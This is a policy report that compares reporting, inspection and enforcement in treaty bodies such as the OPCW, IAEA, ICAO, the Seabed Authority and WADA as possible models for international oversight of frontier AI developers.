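# Reporting, Complaints and Enforcement in International Treaty Bodies as Models for Overseeing AI Developers

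## How treaty bodies oversee compliance, and what exists for AI

A treaty is a written agreement under which states, called its parties, take on legal duties towards one another. Some treaties also have parties that are not states, such as the European Union. International law has no police force, and most states can avoid most international courts, so many treaties set up their own organs, called treaty bodies, to monitor compliance. These bodies cover areas including nuclear material, poison gas, chemicals that thin the ozone layer and working conditions. In the past few years, researchers worried about advanced AI have begun to study them as models for overseeing it.

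Treaty bodies usually have three organs. In the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, all parties meet once a year in a conference that sets policy and approves the budget. Between meetings, a council of 41 parties supervises the work and considers doubts about compliance. A secretariat of permanent staff in The Hague collects the parties' declarations and sends inspectors to check them. The staff establish what is at a site, and delegates, who answer to their governments, vote on how to respond.

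Treaty oversight involves a series of steps. The treaty requires each party to do something, for instance to destroy its stock of nerve agent. The party reports what it holds and what it has done. Specialists or other governments review the report, and inspectors may visit the site to check it. Another party, or in some regimes a private person, may file a complaint. A treaty body then decides whether there has been a breach, and the response can range from technical help to a loss of rights or sanctions. Few regimes include every step. Most of the UN's human rights committees, for example, read reports and hear complaints but run no routine inspections. A gap in the early steps does more damage than one in the later steps, because a treaty body can hardly establish a breach in an activity that nobody had to report.

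All of this oversight depends on consent, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and acquired nuclear weapons; North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. A state can also join with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a particular provision, unless the treaty forbids this (the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its main articles). The people who design a treaty therefore have to bargain over oversight as they do over the rest of the text, because strict inspection achieves little if it keeps out the few states whose sites most need inspecting.

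### Frontier developers and their neighbours

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model does its tasks well. The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. After training, the developer tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether to keep it in-house, sell access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which cannot be undone.

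Private firms make most of these decisions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts under the United Nations, reported that 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of them, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%.

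Outsiders see little of what goes on inside these firms. According to the Panel, the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly get the test data that developers choose to share. AI developers do not face the kind of independent assessment that drug makers and aircraft builders do. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, even if a developer gave them access.

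*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, lists the usual reasons a government would care about an AI developer in another country. Harm from AI crosses borders. Competition between states tempts each of them to neglect safety. The supply chain for AI chips is global, so one country can verify little alone.

Because countries compete over AI, they need to verify each other's promises to limit it. A government that makes its own developers slow down loses ground if a rival's developers carry on in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody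 enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next contender arrived. These are guesses, and the field has moved since, but whatever the exact figures, each side will want to see for itself that the other has stopped or is keeping to the agreed limits.

### What the United Nations has set up

As of December 2026, no global agreement establishes any part of this chain for frontier developers. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a treaty, but it comes from a regional organisation, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by companies. At the global level, the UN has the Scientific Panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

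Both come from one resolution of August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which confines them to non-military matters. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They must synthesise existing research in one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For oversight, this means the Panel works from whatever researchers and companies have already published, unlike the OPCW's secretariat, which works from declarations that parties must make.

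The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said in the accompanying statement, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The report is useful to a treaty designer mainly as a list of what is missing. The Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, most of them at company level and few with any measure of whether they work. It found no comparable standards for evaluating models across countries. It also described a dilemma in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

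The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, opening five days after the release. Attendance counts differ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. By either count, it was the first forum on AI that nearly every government attended.

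Governments agreed on rather little. Three legal scholars compared the national statements for EJIL: Talk! and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was the recurring theme. The scholars found very little about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a danger to peace or security. The co-chairs published their summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging, none of which is about checking what developers do: AI's promise weighed against its risks, the divide in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

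The UN's AI bodies cover almost none of the chain of tasks. No state or company has to report to the Panel. The Dialogue may meet for up to two days a year, and its output is a summary drafted by its two co-chairs. Neither body can send inspectors, take up complaints, or find or penalise breaches.

### Decisions since the Geneva meeting

On 16 October, the President of the General Assembly appointed Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis to co-chair the second Dialogue (The Korea Times, *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*, 2026). The meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs' task is harder this time because, besides hosting a discussion, they must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into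 a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital matters.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates that review to September 2027 and notes that the first co-chairs recorded continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an earlier post from the same New York University centre, argues that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also pulls it towards the lowest common denominator. The General Assembly may use the same review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Nothing on this timetable would require anyone to report before late 2027, and any later requirement would depend on governments wanting one.

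Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), writing from outside government in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, asked for a clear reporting cycle, named leads for each strand of work, and a formal way for those outside government to submit evidence. They suggested drawing on the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns examining one another's human rights records. Such a cycle would provide reporting and review without a new treaty, but it would have no inspectors or penalties. The new co-chairs' mandate does not provide for one.

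Meanwhile, in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce the chance of misunderstanding, and notes that they include no verification or enforcement. The channel was still not working by mid-November, and contact ran mostly through senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

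Other moves point away from a single global body. The declaration in that VOA story's headline commits the United States and nine partners to protect their AI supply chains together, and China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026) describes a Chinese ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance.

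### Proposals for a treaty

There is no agreement to study, so any account of treaty oversight of AI has to rely heavily on proposals. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts the many proposals into seven models by function, including building scientific consensus, building political consensus, enforcing restrictions and sharing benefits. The UN's Panel fits the scientific model and its Dialogue fits the political one. The OPCW and the nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), are precedents for an enforcement body, which AI does not yet have.

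Scholefield and colleagues found that most safety-focused proposals set a threshold for training compute and regulate the models above it. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add another above which nobody could. Compute is attractive because it is physical and countable, and the alternatives are worse. An OPCW inspector can have a laboratory identify a sample, but no test can yet certify that an AI model is safe, as the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged, and small changes in how testers word a question can shift a model's score. Scaling laws, the observed link between compute and capability, have held so far but may not continue to hold, so compute can only pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

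The reviewers' own proposal is fairly typical. Above a compute threshold, developers would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Its technical governance team (Scher and colleagues) has drafted an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. The team defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere, and training above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The upper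 limit is low, since the team notes that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much.

Thresholds alone are a poor guide to how strict a proposal is. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, well below MIRI's thresholds, but they would let a multinational consortium train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft is stricter because it has no such exception and also restricts research into better algorithms. Most other proposals let developers continue if they meet certain conditions.

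The draft exists in two versions, which differ on who would be in charge. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes its three organs and their names from the OPCW. Its council has 15 members. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, since the annotators doubt that the NPT would have survived without those five as central partners, and the other ten go to elected states from all regions. In the research paper, the council begins with just the United States and China and can add members later. The paper's reasons are that these two countries lead in AI and that an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to approve the change. Either country can lose a vote in a council of 15 that decides by majority, but neither can outvote the other in a council of two.

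Both versions try to deal with the fact that a treaty binds only those who consent to it. The book-site text would deny non-parties the right to run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and the paper relies on sanctions where persuasion fails. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its diplomatic position complicates joining any treaty. The annotations to If Anyone Builds It cite a precedent in nuclear oversight, where IAEA inspectors work in Taiwan's facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States, even though Taiwan is outside the NPT.

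MIRI acknowledges that it is not well versed in international law, that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that verification could leak sensitive information. Many experts also reject the premise that a halt is the only acceptable course. But the draft sets out in treaty language who inspects, who decides and what happens to a violator, and most of those rules could serve a licensing scheme as well as a ban.

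## Choosing who is bound: states, companies or both

In MIRI's draft, as in nearly every proposal for an AI treaty, the parties are states. But companies do most of the training, and a treaty puts no direct duty on a company unless the parties arrange for one. Existing regimes reach private firms in five ways, which differ mainly in who is held responsible when a firm breaks the rules: the firm's government, the firm itself or, under a voluntary pledge, hardly anyone.

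### National laws that pass the duty on

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to write its prohibitions into domestic criminal law. Each party must also name a national authority, the agency that carries out the treaty's duties at home and deals with companies. A chemical manufacturer therefore receives its instructions from its own government, even when a request comes from abroad.

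If another country suspects that an American plant has left something out of its declaration, it can ask the US government about it, either directly or through the OPCW, and the convention gives the government ten days to reply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarification of Possible Non-Compliance with the Convention; Challenge Inspection Procedures* gives the firm five working days to provide the information the Department of Commerce requires. Five working days usually take up a full week, so officials have about three days left to check the answer and send it on. Even a plant with nothing to declare may have to admit a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a place where another party suspects a breach.

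The firm answers to the US government, which answers to the other parties, and nobody in The Hague can fine the firm. This is practical because the treaty can rely on existing courts, investigators and penalties instead of creating its own. A similar rule for AI could oblige a developer to explain within a week why a data centre drew more power than its declared training runs would need.

A legislature can weaken a treaty's obligations when it writes them into national law. The US act of 1998 that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. Governments would be more tempted to add such exceptions for AI, since they see their leading developers as national assets.

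### Audits of how well a state supervises its firms

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum aviation safety standards, and its members license the airlines, pilots and airports. Since 1999 ICAO has audited its members to find out whether they enforce the rules they adopt. The auditors assess a country's regulator, not individual airlines.

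An audit works through a long list of set questions. The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Each question belongs to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation, and to one of eight elements of supervision. The elements start with having an aviation law and go on through trained staff, licensing and surveillance to resolving the safety problems that come to light. The state must produce evidence for each answer. If the evidence falls short, the auditors issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". ICAO then calculates a score, which it calls effective implementation:

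effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Questions about things a country does not do, such as designing aircraft, drop out of the sum.

After the audit, the state corrects the deficiencies and submits proof, which ICAO must verify before it closes a finding. ICAO staff can check a new law or written procedure from headquarters, but they have to visit to see whether inspectors are carrying out inspections. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023 and 91.45% after such a visit in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

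Some problems cannot wait for a corrective plan. ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an operator keep using a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns were outstanding in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025). Zimbabwe has since resolved its concern, according to ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026).

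By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audit activities in 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. The average score has risen slowly, from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% at the end of 2024, though the paper that named the six countries puts the 2024 figure at 67.71%. For 2025, Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 69%, while the trade site Aviación al Día gives 69.8%.

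The differences between areas matter more to a treaty designer than the average score. In 2024 states scored 78.3% on having aviation legislation but only 57.1% on resolving known safety issues. Over the previous ten years the score for qualified staff rose by nearly 15 points, while the score for resolving safety issues rose by just two. Governments evidently find it easier to pass laws and train inspectors than to make an airline or airport fix a problem. Scores can also fall. Between 2014 and 2024, scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15.

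ICAO's capacity is small for a job of this size. In 2025 it completed 20 activities, recorded 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). Seven more activities were postponed. The programme relies on experts lent by governments, and a government that does not want auditors can ask for a postponement. In ICAO's parallel programme on aviation security, states asked to postpone roughly 30% of audits between 2022 and 2024.

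It is hard to tell whether the audits prevent crashes. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999, and ICAO attributes this partly to the programme and partly to better technology and other safety measures. Its evidence is a chart that compares actual accidents with a projection from pre-1999 accident rates. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the audits from the effects of everything else that changed in aviation over 25 years.

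A poor result hurts mainly because other governments may act on safety doubts. The EU, for instance, keeps a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. In June 2026 it removed every airline certified in Kyrgyzstan from the list because the country's oversight had improved over 20 years, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*.

An AI version of the audit might check whether a government's inspectors have a legal right to enter data centres, whether it employs people who can evaluate a frontier model, and whether it acts on what they find. Most countries would do badly today, but for most of them this would hardly matter yet, because American and Chinese institutions produce most of the notable models. A good world average would therefore offer little reassurance if either of those two governments failed.

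### Certifying jurisdictions for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization, modelled partly on aviation. It would certify jurisdictions (in practice, states), but not companies or individual AI models, as meeting minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

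National regulators would oversee the developers. Trager and colleagues prefer this to inspections by an international agency because states with leading developers fear that inspectors would carry secrets home. A country without the experts to monitor its firms could ask the new organisation to do so on its behalf. Small states already hand some aviation oversight to regional bodies similarly, though ICAO still holds the state responsible for the result.

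The cleverest part of the proposal is that its trade bans would apply automatically. International sanctions often fail because each government must decide every time whether to bear the cost, and each would prefer that others did. Under this scheme, a state could obtain certification only if its own law already contained the bans. If a jurisdiction then lost its certificate, the bans would take effect unless governments acted together to prevent them.

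The import ban would be difficult to enforce. An airport can turn away an unsafe aircraft, but people can use a foreign model over the internet, and an imported product may show no trace of the model used to design it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods from a handful of makers. Countries might also be reluctant to decertify the United States, since companies all over the world depend on American models and chips, and a trade ban would hurt the countries imposing it.

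The proposal also depends on agreed minimum standards, which ICAO has and AI still lacks, and it excludes military AI. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start and let others join later. That seems realistic, but the group would need to include at least one of the two leading AI countries for its certificates to have much influence.

### Contracts with an international body

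Companies that want to mine the deep seabed sign a contract directly with an international organisation, the International Seabed Authority. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the Authority to manage seabed minerals that lie outside every country's territory. A state that is party to the convention must also sponsor the company.

The Authority and the sponsoring state can then both hold the company to account. The Authority can impose financial penalties for serious violations, or suspend or end the contract. The sponsoring state must have laws that make the company meet its obligations. In a 2011 advisory opinion, judges of the Law of the Sea tribunal held that a sponsoring state is liable for damage only if it neglected its own duties and this led to the damage. If the state has adequate laws and enforces them with care, the company alone must pay for the harm it does.

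Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the convention has 172 parties, including the EU, and that the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. No company has yet applied to the Authority to mine commercially, and its members are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining.

The United States never ratified the convention. Congress passed its own seabed mining law in 1980 as a stopgap while the treaty talks went on. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority, soon applied for American permits through a new US subsidiary.

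The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, published a rule in January 2026 that lets a company apply for exploration and commercial recovery together. The Metals Company did so the next day and expanded its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes how part of that area overlaps with seabed that the company's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries hold under contract from the Authority. In May, NOAA found that the application met the 1980 law's requirements and moved it to the next stage.

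On 30 September conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application by the company. They argue that the agency withheld documents that the law requires it to publish, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs. On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on the combined application by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). That decision concerns certification (Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification*), which means that NOAA considers the company capable and its plans sufficient. The permit comes later, and the company expects the whole process to end by the first quarter of 2027.

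The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas that any country may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The Authority and the European Commission reject this. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so the United States has not overturned the system, but the Authority is no longer the only body to which companies apply for permission to mine. At least seven companies have filed about a dozen applications with NOAA since April 2025. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific that interests miners most, the areas that companies hold or seek under US law are about half as large as those the international system has designated for mining, by Alberts and Alegría's count. These companies risk lawsuits in the United States and in countries that apply the convention through their own laws.

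In a similar AI regime, a developer would sign a contract before a very large training run, and its government would act as sponsor. The contract could give auditors direct access and let the international body withdraw permission without waiting for a national regulator. The Metals Company's case suggests that a developer that disliked the terms would look for a powerful country outside the agreement, and a single country with enough chips and electricity would be sufficient. States would also have to give up more than they did for the seabed, because data centres stand on national territory and no country owned the ocean floor.

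### Private bodies that sign for themselves

In sport, private organisations sign up to the global anti-doping rules directly. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a foundation under Swiss law, maintains the World Anti-Doping Code, and sports federations, Olympic committees and national anti-doping agencies sign it. Governments cannot sign a private code, so they pledge their support through a 2005 UNESCO convention. Governments and the Olympic movement each pay half of WADA's budget.

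The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) can itself hold a signatory to account. If the signatory disputes an accusation, the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne decides. In 2019 WADA declared Russia's anti-doping agency non-compliant and imposed four years of penalties, which the court cut to two years in 2020. Russian athletes had to compete at the Tokyo and Beijing Olympics without their flag or anthem. The rules also bind individual athletes, who must accept them through their federations in order to compete.

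Federations sign because the Olympic Games are open only to sports that follow the Code. The system has much less influence over organizations that do well enough without the Olympics, such as the major North American leagues in baseball, basketball, American football and ice hockey, which are not signatories. Governments can put pressure on WADA by withholding money, as the United States did with its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million after a dispute over WADA's handling of positive tests among Chinese swimmers.

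AI developers could sign a safety code on the same pattern without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify a treaty. But they have no equivalent of the Olympics, something that every developer wants and one gatekeeper controls. Access to advanced chips comes closest. Without such an incentive, the developers least interested in safety would stay out, as the leagues have done. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may also breach competition law.

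### Voluntary commitments and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. The one-page document describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

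The agreement has no legal force, names no agency to supervise it and sets no penalties, as the National Law Review points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not define independence, prescribe what an auditor must test or require anyone to publish the results. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. All six signatories are American, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

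A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment makes a sharper criticism in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. That committee negotiates security agreements with companies, and by law the agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can show that a company has violated a belief. This is a fair reading of the central sentence, though the closing lines are a little firmer. They say the companies "are committed to doing this", but that still gives a court nothing to enforce.

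The follow-up has made the pledges more concrete. The companies met the White House's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to a set of dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, but in January outsiders will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, which the September text gave them no basis for doing.

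One argument for the accord is that it already exists, and six competitors accepted outside auditing in a single afternoon, while the UN has yet to require a report from anyone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a signatory, called it "a significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. The National Law Review makes a better argument, which is that detailed technical rules for AI would soon be out of date, but a duty to have working controls and let an independent party test them could last for years. The accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense. Congress could keep the four layers and add what they lack, such as rules on auditors' independence and on who sees the reports.

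For now, a signatory answers to its own board, its customers and public opinion. A company that lied about having an audit might also face action under US laws against deceptive business practices, but one that quietly did a poor audit probably would not.

### Powers that governments already have

A treaty that relies on national regulators could build on powers already in force, the strongest of which belong to the EU. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered on the European market wherever the developer is based, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15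 million, whichever is higher.

The act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. An AI treaty could build on that clause. The EU has less power over a model that a developer outside the EU keeps for its own use and never offers to Europeans.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, helps with overseeing in-house models. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. California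 cannot join a treaty, because the US Constitution reserves that power to the federal government. The federal government would need a new law, or a formal arrangement with California, before it could promise other countries the information the state collects.

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals for such a law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and allow the government to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not take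 effect for 18 months. Putting the regulator in Commerce would be convenient for a treaty, since the department already puts other countries' questions to American chemical firms.

The most workable combination for AI is probably national law backed by international audits of the regulators. The law would use powers that the EU already has and the United States is considering, and the audits would show other governments whether regulators are using them. Contracts or a private code could later add direct duties for companies, if access to chips depended on them.

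| Route | Example | Who answers to whom | Pressure to comply | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law passes the duty on | US chemical weapons rules | Company to its government; government to other parties | National courts and fines | A government may shield its own developers |
| International audit of state supervision | ICAO; proposal by Trager and colleagues | State to the international body; company to its national regulator | Loss of access to foreign markets | No agreed standards, and excluding the US or China is costly |
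| Contract under a sponsoring state | International Seabed Authority | Company to the international body and to its sponsor | Penalties or loss of the contract | A company can turn to a powerful non-party |
| Private bodies sign a code | World Anti-Doping Agency | Signatory to the agency, with appeal to arbitration | Exclusion from the Olympics | No comparable gatekeeper yet |
| Voluntary commitments | White House Accord | Company to its own board and the public | Reputation | No legal duty, and the company picks its auditor |

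## Deciding what must be declared, and how to count it

A national regulator can pass on only what the law requires companies to report, so the drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide early what a report contains. Rules for regular reporting must specify what parties count, the quantity at which reporting becomes mandatory, how often parties report, who signs, and who may read the report. A party's formal statement under these rules is called a declaration.

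### Four ways of keeping an account

Nuclear oversight works by weight. States that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons must account to the IAEA for their uranium, plutonium and thorium. They divide their facilities into zones called material balance areas, and the operator of each zone records everything that enters or leaves. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator takes stock and closes the books:

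material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured stock is rarely zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA checks whether the gap is bigger than measurement error can explain. It judges the gap against the "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The national authority reports each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and the IAEA keeps the figures confidential. States with very little material can sign a simplified protocol that suspends most of these requirements.

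The books can balance perfectly while an undeclared plant goes up somewhere else. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Part of the trouble was a badly timed reporting rule. Under the old version, which still applied to Iran, a state had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build for years without telling anyone. The IAEA's board had changed the rule in 1992 to require notice as soon as a government decides to build, but Iran did not accept the change until 2003. (Inspectors also found that Iran had broken reporting rules that did apply to it.)

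Chemicals are harder to keep track of, because thousands of ordinary factories handle substances that could go into a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts these substances into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents and mustard gas, and a party may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine and protective research. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and can be made into mustard gas in one step. A plant must declare it from one tonne a year. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that plastics makers now use in bulk, and a plant must declare it from 30 tonnes a year. A plant that makes nothing on the lists must still declare itself if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals.

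The national authority submits each year's figures within 90 days of the year's end, and a forecast for scheduled chemicals before the next year starts. For Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, companies report production in broad bands, for example 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so inspectors can judge how big a plant is without the company revealing much to competitors. Any list goes out of date. Parties added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2020, two years after an attacker used one in the English city of Salisbury.

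The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that thin the ozone layer, needs only a few numbers from each country. By 30 September, every party reports how much of each substance it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. Consumption is then a matter of arithmetic:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The secretariat multiplies each amount by the substance's ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the damage one kilogram does compared with a kilogram of the refrigerant CFC-11. This puts dozens of chemicals on a single scale, so a party can meet its limit with any mix it chooses. The secretariat publishes totals by group of substances.

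In most recent years, at least 98% of the 198 parties have eventually sent their figures, though some miss the deadline. Atmospheric measurements also provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although parties had declared almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The text of the Biological Weapons Convention does not require routine declarations. Since 1987, parties have instead exchanged yearly forms, known as confidence-building measures, under a political agreement reached at a review conference. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. They are due by 15 April, and each government chooses whether to make its answers public. A small support unit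 in Geneva collects the forms but has no mandate to check them.

Somewhat more than half of the convention's nearly 190 parties have sent a return in recent years, but for most of the scheme's history fewer than half did. Some returns have also been false. The Soviet Union took part while running a huge secret weapons programme, and Wasil and colleagues note that it took defectors to expose the programme.

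| Regime | What parties count | When the duty starts | Interval | Legal duty? | Share that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Weight of nuclear material | Almost any amount, with relief for small holders | Monthly changes and regular stocktaking | Yes | Not compared here |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weight of listed chemicals, by plant | From grams to 200 tonnes, depending on the list | Yearly, with forecasts | Yes | Not compared here |
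| Montreal Protocol | Weight, adjusted for damage to ozone | Any amount | Yearly | Yes | 98% or more in most recent years |
| Biological weapons returns | Laboratories, programmes, outbreaks | No quantity | Yearly | No, political only | Somewhat more than half |

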